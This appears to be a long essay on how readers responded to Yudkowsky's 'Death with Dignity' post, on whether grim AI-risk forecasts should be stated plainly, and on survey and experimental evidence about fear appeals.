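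A user called P. wrote that the post had "finally convinced me to try to solve alignment". P. had also been reading a report from Christiano's research center on how to get an AI model to reveal what it knows, and was unimpressed by its plan for using a solution. From the two texts, P. concluded that nobody knew what to do and that the experts could not be relied on to save the world. Another commenter described "very much" the same experience and had decided to "somewhat radically re-orient my life". A third, Aditya, could no longer leave the problem to the experts either, and did not find the post demotivating, because Yudkowsky "is not a god, and it ain't over until the fat lady sings."

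None of these readers said that dignity had motivated them. They had assumed that competent people were dealing with the problem, and Yudkowsky told them otherwise. Aditya did not accept his forecast either, and was happy to imagine a utopia within one lifetime. The MIT student had treated the forecast as something to accept or reject completely, and either choice led away from working on alignment. Readers who believed Yudkowsky about the state of the research but doubted his odds had a reason to help.

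A user called deepy wrote that the thought of their family, friends and future children all dying soon was more motivating than a high-paid job, and that they were considering working on the problem. But if the probability of success were literally zero, deepy would "probably go into art or something". Yudkowsky had written "0%" as a figure of speech, and that distinction mattered a good deal for this reader.

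Most of these comments record intentions, some of them modest. P. planned to spend four days in mid-April thinking about alignment, and expected it to remain a hobby because there were no suitable organizations nearby in Europe. The newcomer birdy, who was not yet 18 and wrote that as few people as possible should give up trying to see the world as it is, took the most definite action in the thread. Someone suggested the Atlas Fellowship, a program for high-school students, and birdy applied. The suggestion contributed at least as much to that application as Yudkowsky's post did.

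Other readers felt better without saying that they would do anything differently. One was "calmer after reading this" and doubted that it had demotivated anyone, because people can control whether they die with dignity but not whether the world is saved. Mawrak replied that it had demotivated them. Another reader sent the post to their father, an old man who did not know why anybody was worried about AGI. The father wrote back, "No one gets out alive. No one. You should pray." The reader said that this somehow helped.

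### The claim that it brought in most newcomers

A year or more later, a commenter wrote that, judging from occasional conversations with new people, they would not be surprised if a majority of those who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 had done so mainly because of this post. Most of these newcomers said they had not realized how dire things looked, or had thought "the MIRI folks were on it or something".

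Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, thought this "quite unlikely", though he said the answer might depend on what counts as getting into alignment, or on whether one gives more weight to the people who matter most to the field. Habryka also doubted that it was true of most newcomers, but he had heard them say this sort of thing very often over the previous year or two, and he said "Death with Dignity" was "definitely the single post I've seen most frequently cited."

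Habryka was well placed to notice, and the newcomers' explanations match what P. and Aditya had written in the thread, so it seems safe to say that the post drew a fair number of people into the field. The majority claim is much less certain. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a good many people must have become interested in AI because of it and read Yudkowsky afterwards. They could honestly name his post as an influence even if they would have come anyway. Newcomers who meet the head of LessWrong are also unusually likely to have read LessWrong.

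Habryka also can't learn much from newcomers about the people who stayed away. Suppose the post brought 50 people into alignment and put off 200 others who had been considering it. The 50 would turn up at workshops and mention the post when asked how they got there. The 200 would be writing software or studying medicine, and nobody would ask them. Habryka would hear the post praised more than any other, even though the field would have had 150 more people without it. The post could just as well have brought in more people than it put off, and his impression would be the same.

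The comments on the post are also weak evidence of how its readers felt. There are 546 on LessWrong, many by the same few people, and far more people must have read the post without commenting. Some readers may have closed the page in despair, and those who felt nothing had little reason to comment. Others may have hidden their distress because Yudkowsky was reading, or exaggerated their resolve. The votes are no better as a measure of morale. One reader upvoted the post because they wanted to give Yudkowsky a hug that would actually improve things, and "no such hug exists but the upvote button is right there."

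The post could hurt readers, as it did Kenny, Mawrak and the reader who cried, but it could also motivate them, as it did P. and Aditya. Measuring its average effect would have required asking a sample of readers about their plans before they read it and again afterward, preferably with a comparison group of similar people who had not read it. Controlled studies of grim messages on other subjects come closer to this design.

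A comparison group would also have helped separate the post's effects from those of other news that month. Google and OpenAI both announced impressive new models in the first week of April. Early in the thread, the commenter Not Relevant argued that there might be time for a much larger research effort. Not Relevant soon wrote that the past week's evidence pointed to AGI within 5 to 15 years, and published a separate post saying it was time to "pull the fire alarm". Someone who knew only that Not Relevant had read Yudkowsky's post in early April and become much more alarmed would probably have blamed the post.

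### Hope, dignity and playing to your outs

Some readers accepted that the odds were bad but wanted a different way to live with them. The short restatement of Yudkowsky's post, also titled *MIRI’s Death With Dignity but in 80 seconds*, defends his choice of dignity by comparing it with hope. Both can motivate a person, but hope does so by changing the belief that nothing one does will make survival likely to the belief that something will. Beliefs support one another, so a false one leads to further mistakes. A researcher who decides to believe that AGI is thirty years away will choose slow projects and see no hurry about anything else. On this argument, dignity does less damage because it changes a person's goal and still lets them see the world accurately.

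The restatement admits that a new goal can also lead people astray, and likens the change to "Trying to Try". The comparison is awkward for Yudkowsky, whose 2008 essay of that title attacked people who aim to make an effort instead of aiming to succeed, because they can satisfy themselves that they tried and then stop. AI_WAIFU had much the same worry about dignity.

The restatement's author also compared dignity to the attitude of soldiers in a hopeless battle, who do not persuade themselves that a miracle is coming but resolve to fight to the last breath. The author advised everyone to try the mindset for an hour or two, and assumed that people who found it harmful would not use it. People may be able to drop the attitude that way, but the post also contained a forecast, and the three people who lost a day could not stop thinking about the post when they wanted to.

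Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, gave the post a sympathetic reading that several commenters recommended. One of them summarized it as saying that people should work to raise the odds of survival and avoid rash acts far outside normal behavior, because nobody can calculate all the consequences. The summary added that an act that looks bad to many people probably is bad. This version keeps the post's advice without most of its gloom. Peter McCluskey, whose first reaction had been almost as negative as that of the reader who felt they were going crazy, said that Leahy's version had partly changed his mind.

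Ladish also wanted to keep hope. The idea of playing to your outs came up when Ladish was discussing the post with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix, and Rose mentioned what good Magic players do when they are losing. A player might face certain defeat on the next turn with 30 cards left in the deck, two of which would win the game at once if the player has saved enough resources to use them. Spending those resources now would only make the defeat less lopsided, so the player should save them for the one-in-fifteen chance of winning.

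Ladish's idea differs from the wishful thinking that Yudkowsky condemns in Q2 because the Magic player still expects to lose 14 times out of 15. Yudkowsky's wishful planner starts to believe the lucky card is coming and stops noticing signs that it isn't. Ladish wrote, both on LessWrong and on a personal site, that hope and long odds "aren’t mutually exclusive", and that thinking about a glorious future made it easier to get up each morning. Ladish pictured the Magic player as careful and engaged, and the person dying with dignity as peaceful but no longer fighting.

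A commenter pointed out that in a game the worst win is better than the best loss, so a losing player only has to find the move most likely to win. In life, the harm a move does also matters. A drastic measure might be worth a great deal of suffering if it improved humanity's chances by 2 percentage points, but might not be if it improved them by 0.02 points. Somebody who thinks only about outs, the remaining ways to win, will take the best one available without asking whether it is good enough. Ladish had told readers that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work, but the commenter asked whether, when every plan is unlikely to work, the most promising one might be violent.

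Raemon disliked "dying with dignity" as a slogan but was not convinced by Ladish's replacement, "play to your outs". He expected that a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership would do a lot of random things at cross-purposes. The phrase gave him "the illusion of having a strategy-and-life-philosophy" without directing his attention anywhere useful, and he suspected that people liked it mainly because it was less depressing. Ladish answered that having too few people trying to come up with good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. He thought Yudkowsky was great at finding flaws in plans, but that this did not motivate anyone to make more plans.

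One commenter who preferred Yudkowsky's version argued that it would help later. If survival depends on a miracle shortly before AGI arrives, the people in a position to use it should not be panicking for the first time. They would do better to come to terms with the danger while it still seems distant, and the commenter thought it was a bad sign if the idea was already too demotivating for them to think about. The commenter admitted to knowing basically nothing about psychology. The argument also assumes that people who accept the danger early will still be working on it years later, which AI_WAIFU and Mawrak doubted about themselves.

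People can face the odds of survival without measuring their efforts in dignity. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, wrote a post against using dignity points as motivation, but he did not need comforting illusions to keep going. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had compared giving up the need to believe in success to noticing one's feet on the ground, and called the ground a more joyful place to live even when death looks likelier. Turner replied that this rang true to him, though it had been false during some periods of his life.

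Bensinger suspected that no single attitude would suit everyone. He advised people to try several and keep whichever worked, because "you're the world's leading expert on yourself." When a commenter on Ladish's essay suggested asking which frame was best for a particular person, Bensinger called it one of the most useful comments in the discussion. Raemon's suspicion is a problem for this advice, because people can usually tell whether an attitude makes them feel better, but it is much harder to tell whether it leads them to better work.

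Another commenter had used both attitudes at different times. They went through something like mourning in October 2017 and thought it was important for them. But they did not think that mood was "the right air to be breathing hour-to-hour", and expected many people who had taken in Yudkowsky's warnings to do better daily work by thinking about their outs, the ways they might still succeed.

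## Whether such pessimism should be stated plainly

Yudkowsky knew that plain talk about doom might make some people behave badly, but he defended it in the post. In Q3, Q4 and Q5, his imaginary reader suggests panicking, then lying to keep people calm, then staying quiet, and Yudkowsky rejects all three. Readers objected that his bluntness would repel outsiders, that he had announced doom without giving his reasons, and that despair might drive someone to violence. The argument was still going in 2026 and had spread from LessWrong to lawmakers and AI companies.

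### Panic, lies and silence

In Q3 the reader asks about running through the streets wailing of doom. Yudkowsky recommends having the breakdown in a bedroom or with a trusted friend. He argues that onlookers would associate his view of AI with people who can't control themselves, which would leave everyone who held it in a worse position if an unexpected hope turned up. So he cared how the message looked to outsiders, although some critics doubted it.

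In Q4, the reader proposes pretending that everything is fine, arguing that calm people would not get in the way and that a group that exaggerated its chances could raise more money from its supporters. Yudkowsky replies that if good people were liars, their words would carry no information, and they could no longer coordinate with others or among themselves.

Suppose an outsider thinks a new AI system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and knows that honest researchers warn about 90 per cent of dangerous systems and 10 per cent of safe ones. A warning then raises the outsider's estimate of danger from 50 to 90 per cent. If researchers say whatever is useful to them, they may be just as likely to warn about a safe system as a dangerous one, and the outsider would then learn nothing from a warning.

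Such lies would also be hard to take back. Yudkowsky argued that if hope does appear, people will have to act on it together and quickly, and those who had spent years deceiving them would have to explain that the earlier reassurances were false. He asked why anyone should believe them then. Vaniver added that people who say alignment is easy may attract researchers to the field, but they also tell AI developers that they can carry on because somebody else is dealing with the danger.

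This is a good argument against lying, but it doesn't oblige anyone to volunteer bad news, since a researcher who says nothing in public hasn't deceived anybody. Yudkowsky needed a separate argument for speaking up, which he gave in Q5. He wrote that caution hadn't worked and that there were "no plans left to avoid disrupting". He also thought that in the worlds where people survive, it is partly because they talked about the problem, even at the risk of alarming others.

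His first reason depends on his forecast. If he was too gloomy, there were still plans worth protecting, and panic could have damaged them. He was therefore arguing for the least caution in the case where caution would be most valuable. His second reason is also a guess about worlds nobody has seen, but it makes some sense, because people can't help with a problem they haven't heard of. Until they read the post, P. and Aditya had assumed that the experts had alignment under control.

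### Why people voted for it

About a dozen people answered the reader who asked why anyone would upvote the post. Some agreed with it. One wrote that the post contained true and useful things about how to keep the world from ending, and that making people happier was not LessWrong's purpose. Richard Kennaway also thought the post was true and important, but he had no ideas for solving the problem and planned to keep cultivating a garden.

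Others upvoted the post because they valued candor. Bensinger's main reason was that he liked the push to talk openly about one's picture of the world. He also thought the advice would help a minority of people working on these risks, though not a tiny one. Vanessa Kosoy disagreed with the post but upvoted it, reasoning that people are more likely to reach the truth together if they share what they believe. Kosoy also found it useful to learn what Yudkowsky thought, as did a reader who wanted to know which future Yudkowsky considered most likely and trusted MIRI's reasoning enough to adopt the same view.

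Several votes had little to do with the forecast. The reader who wished they could give Yudkowsky a hug was expressing sympathy. Another disagreed with him about half the time, including on fundamental matters, but liked an attitude that would help if he was right and would not kill anyone if he was wrong. A third voted "out of emotional reflex" and enjoyed his writing. The commenter who admired the private draft of his arguments found the public post opaque and wasn't sure it did more good than harm, but strongly upvoted it, reasoning that even 5 per cent of the draft's value would be enough.

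The post did equally well in LessWrong users' review of 2022. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 168 of that year's 5,330 posts reached the final vote after nominations and reviews. "Death with Dignity" came second, behind Yudkowsky's own "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". Voters could rate a post as roughly good (1 point), important (4 points) or extremely important (9 points), but none of these ratings meant that the post was true.

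Christiano's "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", which disputes much of "AGI Ruin", came third. The two posts also received similar totals in ordinary votes, with 905 points for Yudkowsky's and 887 for Christiano's. Nobody could accept everything in both, so many voters must have been rewarding a contribution to the argument. The same is probably true of "Death with Dignity". Its high rank is good evidence that LessWrong's members wanted Yudkowsky to say such things, but it doesn't show that they believed him.

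### Public relations

The user Yitz approved of stating beliefs honestly, even painful ones, but warned that people outside the rationalist community do not value radical honesty. Yitz called Yudkowsky terrible at public relations and thought good relations with outsiders might matter enough to save the world. One of Yitz's brothers had decided not to worry about AGI because Yudkowsky, the field's best-known alarmist, struck him as cultish. Yitz also knew of someone with enormous cultural influence who had lost interest in the community after hearing, wrongly, that it was associated with the alt-right.

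These people were reacting to an older reputation. The brother's main examples were Yudkowsky's secrecy about some experiments and "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who did not help create it. Yudkowsky had banned discussion of the basilisk on LessWrong, which made it famous. He did harm in that case by suppressing an idea, so the example is an odd argument for saying less.

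A commenter replied that without Yudkowsky far fewer people would believe in the danger. Yitz then narrowed the criticism, saying that Yudkowsky was very good at persuading one kind of audience but bad at avoiding a poor reputation with everyone else. Another commenter considered him one of the best they had seen at capturing attention, but terrible at getting people to do what he wanted once he had it. This second complaint is more serious for his case in Q5, because speaking plainly may get people to take AGI seriously, and some of them may respond by building it.

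The user TAG thought the obvious solution was to hire public-relations staff, since every person the community puts off makes disaster a little more likely. Vaniver saw two difficulties. First, if Bob wants a giant explosion and you think giant explosions will kill everyone, you can't say so without making an enemy of Bob. Second, people who already know their plan can focus on promoting it, but people who are still looking for one need to think aloud, which has a downside.

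TAG answered that the community's prominent enemies were not offended AI developers. One of them had been put off by a discussion of race and IQ, which the community could easily have avoided. The user jeronimo196 objected that good public relations puts a filter between what people think and what they say. TAG replied that honesty is different from frankness, and that a filter doesn't require lying. TAG is right about the distinction. A filter could remove race and IQ without removing anything the community needs to say about AI, but it would have to leave in the risk of extinction, because that is what the community is trying to warn people about.

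Another user, green_leaf, doubted that people who judge ideas by their social standing would have contributed much anyway. Yitz pointed out that green_leaf had probably never studied Scientology's doctrines closely either. People have to ignore most strange groups to get anything done, so an intelligent outsider may dismiss a true warning for sensible reasons.

The best evidence in the thread came from a founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit less than a year old. The founder said it had worked with a media strategist who was a former journalist and member of parliament. It wrote six newspaper articles that warned about extinction as explicitly as possible while following the strategist's advice, and leading papers printed four of them. Its members had also met the chairwoman of the parliamentary committee on digitization. These results suggest that people can state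 the danger openly and still take professional advice on how to word it, though a few articles don't change a country's policy.

### Doom without the argument

Gaensbauer mainly complained that Yudkowsky asserted an extreme probability of doom without explaining it. Yudkowsky also seemed to think that nearly everyone else's alignment research would fail. Gaensbauer asked whether the other researchers were supposed to give up or work for MIRI. He said that some of them felt "hung out to dry".

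A commenter who wanted laws against AGI explained why the missing argument also mattered outside the field. LessWrong's ideas reach the public through a chain of writers: Scott Alexander reads the site, the economist Tyler Cowen reads Alexander, and the journalist Malcolm Gladwell reads Cowen. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky's claim had got no further than Alexander because it rested on intuition. Alexander could not check it, and even if he believed it, he would have had only an intuition to pass on.

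Bensinger replied that MIRI had published its long chat logs for this purpose. He thought that saying more might clear something up, but that people might not read it. For the moment he preferred to share too much and let others write summaries. Gaensbauer noted that Alexander had summarized only one of the conversations. MIRI had given its reasons, but a newcomer who started with "Death with Dignity" would read the conclusion first and have to look for the reasons elsewhere.

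Two months later, on 5 June 2022, Yudkowsky published his reasons for pessimism in a single numbered list, "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". One reason, which he had given before, is that people must align a dangerously capable AGI on the first real attempt. Another is that training a system to produce good results doesn't ensure that its goal is to produce them. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans invented contraception.

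Other researchers could now dispute particular steps. Christiano published his reply two weeks later. An essay called "On A List of Lethalities" and a post collecting the DeepMind alignment team's opinions on the arguments also reached the final vote in LessWrong's review. In April, most readers could only decide whether to trust Yudkowsky, which is how the MIT student's friends had approached the post.

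Even after the list, a commenter called DPiepgrass thought that Yudkowsky had not shown why imperfect alignment should lead to doom in nearly every kind of AGI. DPiepgrass found many of the points plausible but barely supported, and did not finish reading. The commenter also predicted that if the first AGI arrives and everyone is still alive, AI enthusiasts will quote Yudkowsky's most sweeping lines back at him, perhaps while there is still time for alignment work and MIRI most needs people to listen. Yudkowsky could answer that he never said AGI would kill everyone at once, but few people would remember the qualification.

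### Despair and violence

*Death and Desperation*, a short LessWrong post, is about readers who might turn to violence rather than give up. Its author understood Yudkowsky's position but worried that it left vulnerable people feeling trapped. The community teaches its members that they can make a difference if they do something. For a person who thinks their family is about to die, the author wrote, "do something" becomes a war cry, and bombing an OpenAI data center may seem like the only hope left, however unlikely to work. The author worried most about people who were already lonely or depressed and dreamed of becoming humanity's savior.

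The post stood at −3 after five votes when a reader strongly upvoted it. That reader wanted to direct volatile people's energy into something productive. The author suggested offering them support, or ways to help others, but didn't know how this would work. Nobody in the brief discussion mentioned an actual attack or threat.

Yudkowsky had tried to prevent this reaction in Q4, where he argued that no extreme and unethical act would really save the world. But a frightened reader can believe the forecast, which comes first and takes a few lines, and reject the ethics, which are subtle and take several pages. The imaginary reader in Q5 raises this possibility. Yudkowsky accepts that some people may do unhelpful things, and offers as a remedy the "easy line of retreat" that leads into the April Fools' answer. That may calm readers willing to stop believing the forecast, but it doesn't help those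 who still believe it.

Readers need to take the same care with Yudkowsky's later statements. In a 2023 article for *Time* magazine, he wrote that governments enforcing a worldwide ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He meant action by states under an international agreement, which is very different from a bombing by one person. But a desperate person may remember only that he thinks some data centers are worth bombing. This seems a strong reason to repeat the ethical argument wherever the forecast appears, but a weaker reason to hide the forecast, since people would then hear it from others who leave the ethics out.

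### One standard for good and bad news

Bensinger suspected that critics like Gaensbauer were holding pessimists to a higher standard than optimists. He argued that high and low estimates of p(doom) are both claims about the world, and that an ideal reasoner would give them about the same scrutiny. If pessimists had to meet stricter rules, they would censor themselves.

To illustrate the danger he described, suppose five researchers put p(doom) at 10 per cent and five put it at 90, so the average is 50. If three of the pessimists keep quiet because people demand more of them, the average of the other seven is 33 per cent. Everyone who spoke was honest, but outsiders get a figure well below the whole group's average.

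Applying the same rules to every speaker does not guarantee an accurate impression either, because frightening claims may spread more widely. If all ten researchers speak but people read each gloomy estimate three times as often as each hopeful one, the average estimate they see is 70 per cent. Which distortion is larger probably depends on the audience, since people who work in AI companies may hear too little pessimism and people who read LessWrong every evening may hear too much.

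The harder case is a claim that may hurt people more than its opposite would. A doctor should examine a scan with equal care whether it seems to show a tumor or not, but should take more care in telling the patient about a tumor. Likewise, Yudkowsky's forecast doesn't become less likely because it made a reader cry, but the possible harm is a reason to think about timing, wording and what help to offer. An optimist has less need to worry about those. But a developer who wrongly believes that alignment is easy may endanger far more people than a frightening post does.

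Bensinger's argument therefore holds for how much evidence a claim needs, but it doesn't excuse careless delivery. It also doesn't do much to answer Gaensbauer, who had asked for reasons and denied wanting a special rule for pessimists. Someone who announced without argument that AI was virtually certain to be safe would deserve the same complaint. A forecast near 0 or 100 per cent needs more support than one near the middle. The April Fools' ending also made the post a poor test of candor, because some readers could not tell which parts were candid.

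The value of hearing bad news also depends on what the hearer can do with it. An alignment researcher can change projects and a government adviser can change a recommendation, but a frightened teenager may be able to do very little. Yudkowsky published the post on an open website for all of them, so he could not tailor it to each.

### Soares on courage

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares urged people who work with politicians to say what they believe "loudly and often". He argued that listeners notice shame, and that if speakers sound embarrassed to believe in the danger of extinction, listeners will treat it as an embarrassing thing to believe.

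He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. They still softened their message, and even the boldest of them suggested only that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official had much bigger worries, and answered that AI might start improving itself, perhaps within three years, and that superintelligence might wipe out humanity.

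Soares's main evidence was the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The two approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. People they reached through distant acquaintances, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also responded well. Most of the famous people they emailed without an introduction did not reply, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

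That is a good result for such a blunt title, but it is weak evidence of how most people would react. The seven were not a random sample, and even if they had been, five favorable answers would fit a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 96 per cent. The endorsers had also been offered a whole book of argument, which readers of "Death with Dignity" had not. Bensinger said the praise would have been surprising even if he and his colleagues had picked out only the best of it. The praise shows that some eminent people will publicly support a stark message, but not how many. The LessWrong moderator who chose to feature the essay regretted having been too cautious in the past, but found Soares's case only "moderately convincing" and wanted proper research on which kinds of rhetoric work.

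Soares also discussed SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He noted that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, and he thought it looked "fishy" to ask for annual reports if you believed everyone was going to die.

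He admitted that each of them had interpreted the same events to fit what they already thought. When the endorsements came in, the friend said they were "slightly breaking" their picture of what was politically acceptable. But the friend still wasn't sure a bolder bill would have done better, because boldness might have failed in 2023 even if it works in 2025.

### How plain is plain

In the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed that people should not sound ashamed of their concerns. But he thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so. In his view, the listener may wonder whether you take them for an idiot or whether you are an ideologue, and will find it harder to say that they disagree. He preferred to signal that some claims, such as "AI is a huge deal", are easier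 to accept than others, such as the idea that an AI might want to take our things.

Soares agreed that speakers should take account of what their listeners believe. But he worried about people who argue over whether the risk is 25 or 90 per cent and convey only uncertainty, when they are quite sure that the race to build superintelligence is reckless. In his examples, it is courageous to tell someone that AI is their most likely cause of death if you believe it, but not to talk about terrorists with bioweapons if you are really afraid of superintelligence.

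Shlegeris thought a stronger SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass, and asked whose vote it would have changed. Soares recalled expecting this at the time but hoping for a better public conversation, though he said hindsight might have affected his memory. They also disagreed about why Washington had become more receptive. Shlegeris gave almost all the credit to improvements in AI itself. Soares replied that congressional staff had received him surprisingly well as early as the summer of 2023, and that blunt people had been doing the groundwork ever since. AI was improving during the same years, so his anecdotes don't show how much each factor contributed.

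A commenter who thought in terms of a 25 per cent risk said they could not simply say "stop", because in many possible futures a movement to stop AI would make matters much worse. They compared it to Iranian leftists who called the Shah's regime ridiculous and said it had to go. The leftists had a point, but what followed depended on how the regime fell. Somebody replied that many people with this view do wish AI development would stop, yet leave outsiders thinking they want it to continue. The commenter admitted to having made that mistake and now tries to mention the wish as well. Someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent needs more words to be candid than someone who puts it at 99, because they have to convey both their alarm and their doubts about the remedy.

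The closest thing to a practical test came from someone who had spent about a year at the campaign group PauseAI. They had expected to recruit people through other complaints about AI and persuade them about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The organizers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The campaigner now thinks extinction should be at the center of everything the group does. These failures are evidence against the indirect approach, at least as PauseAI tried it, but they don't show that leading with extinction recruits more people.

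Some participants wanted candor to go further. One argued that people who believe AI companies are endangering everyone's children should call the companies' staff evil, because otherwise nobody will believe they mean it. TsviBT, another user, distinguished between doing evil and being evil, and warned that accusing people of being evil makes it harder for them to change their minds. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected strongly to comparisons with Nazis in the thread and said they did not make him want to talk to the people who made them. He did accept blunt statements of the danger. He took the risk from AI very seriously and had ordered Soares's book in advance.

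In a message that Bensinger passed on, Soares described courage and politeness as nearly independent of each other. You can politely tell a senator that you think AI will probably kill everyone, add that the senator need not agree, and offer to work together on other things in the meantime.

### Candor from people who are less pessimistic

In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, wrote a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He called the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI "enormously important". Bensinger thought the phrase might be a polite way of describing a chance of one in 10,000. Shlegeris told him that MacAskill's estimate was more like 5 per cent, 500 times as high, and that MacAskill considered the AI companies reckless.

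Shlegeris thought the review was clear enough and that Bensinger had misread it. Bensinger accepted some of the blame, because he had been thinking of MacAskill's older and more hopeful views, but he still expected other readers to make the same mistake. A numerical estimate of the risk would have prevented Bensinger's misreading. MacAskill did not have to repeat MIRI's conclusions, but people with moderate views also need to state them plainly, or others will guess the size of the risk for themselves.

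In 2026 Bensinger accused Anthropic of an "egregious candor gap". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in an interview that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Bensinger replied that hardly anyone outside the field would know what that meant. He added that Amodei had told lawmakers that long-term risks were abstract and distant, while expecting very powerful AI soon. Bensinger wanted to judge the company by the average of its statements, weighted by prominence, and he thought that average sounded like business as usual.

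Scott Alexander objected that Anthropic's leaders did say they were worried, and did not call the situation hopeless because they did not think it was. He also accused MIRI of undermining every strategy except its own. Bensinger answered that he had never asked Anthropic's leaders to call the situation hopeless. A company can believe it has a fair chance of solving alignment and still warn the public plainly that failure could kill most people. Shlegeris thought Bensinger had badly misrepresented what people at Open Philanthropy believed, and Bensinger apologized for his sloppy wording.

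Bensinger's test is fair, since people mostly hear what a speaker makes prominent, but he applied it with examples and did not count Anthropic's statements. The test is also awkward for "Death with Dignity", whose most prominent parts were a joke in the title and an opening that called survival "unattainable". A reader who stopped there would have missed the advice to keep working and the argument against desperate acts.

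## What surveys and experiments say about grim messages

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on "Death with Dignity" or tracked the morale of AI safety workers before and after April 2022. Bensinger's 2021 survey covered risk, not mood. A rise in people's p(doom) after the post would not show that they had become less willing to work. But researchers have tested shorter, milder warnings about AI, disease and climate change, mostly on the public. These warnings usually moved people a little toward the recommended action, and more so when they included assurance that the action would work.

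### Warnings about AI

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford who posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One focused on the dangers, one focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

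The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger the most. Nine per cent of its readers rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. It also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, partly because its readers were more confident that regulation would work, but the differences between the articles could easily be due to chance.

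People who read either the frightening or the hopeful article were more likely than the control group to say they would look into the risks or talk to someone about them in the next six months. These effects were small, but they count against the idea that fear by itself paralyzes people. Johanna warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter added that with only one article per emotion, some other feature of the articles might explain the results. The experiment also left out the most discouraging part of Yudkowsky's message, that regulation or a pause was bound to fail.

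Critics of extinction warnings often worry that the warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. According to Neuroscience News, stories about future catastrophes made people more concerned about those catastrophes but no less concerned about present problems such as bias and disinformation, which worried them more. This suggests that concern about one danger does not reduce concern about another, but the experiments did not test how researchers would divide their limited working hours.

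Extinction ranked last of six themes when people compared messages directly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each theme and tested them on 1,063 people, who saw four messages in each of 15 rounds and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. People aged 18 to 24 ranked extinction fourth.

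This method ranks messages, but it cannot show that any of them discourages people, because one theme would have finished last even if all 18 messages had made people keener to act. A high rank does not guarantee action either. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely linked the threat to those jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people in AI safety are unusually able to hear about mortal danger and stay effective. That may be true, but people put off by the early warnings would never have joined the field. Those who joined had mostly heard that the problem was terrible and needed more people. They may not take it as well when they are told a few years later that their work will probably fail.

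*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) studied a group closer to Yudkowsky's audience: AI experts, who read several texts about AI safety and liked an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell best. Afterward they were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to think that researchers should be concerned, but the changes were too small to establish that the reading had any effect. People who know a subject well may be hard to move with a single text, which would limit both the harm and the good a gloomy one could do. The result may not carry over to Yudkowsky's post, however, because the texts argued that safety research matters, while he argued that most of it was hopeless.

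Audiences also hold different views before they hear a message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of people at a Harvard event, compares earlier polls on a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Seventy per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, compared with about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The polls also differed in timing and context. Still, such a large gap makes it risky to assume that alignment researchers would react to a warning as the general public does.

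### Fear and the promise that something works

For decades, psychologists have studied "fear appeals", messages that describe a danger to persuade people to act on it, for example by quitting smoking or getting vaccinated. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 248 samples totaling 27,372 participants. On average, people who saw a frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on the attitudes, intentions or behavior it recommended than people who saw a milder message or none. This is a modest effect. A randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58 per cent of the time.

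The effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that they could carry out the recommended action or that it would help, and 0.21 when it did not. Frightening messages without such assurance therefore still worked on average, although some psychologists had predicted that they would backfire. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening did not seem to help or hurt, though only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

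Some individual experiments did find negative effects. In one about bulimia, the message that cast doubt on people's ability to act had an effect of −0.60, and the encouraging version 1.40. Both figures are very uncertain because each comparison included only 22 people.

Trippenbach and colleagues based part of their case on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from that theory and found support for none of them. One result leaned toward the theory, though the margins of error overlapped. Messages that asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem had an average effect of −0.11 if they mentioned death and 0.48 if they did not, and the second figure comes from only six samples. Alignment researchers who hear that everyone will die and that their favorite project is useless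 are in a somewhat similar position to the people whose messages mentioned death.

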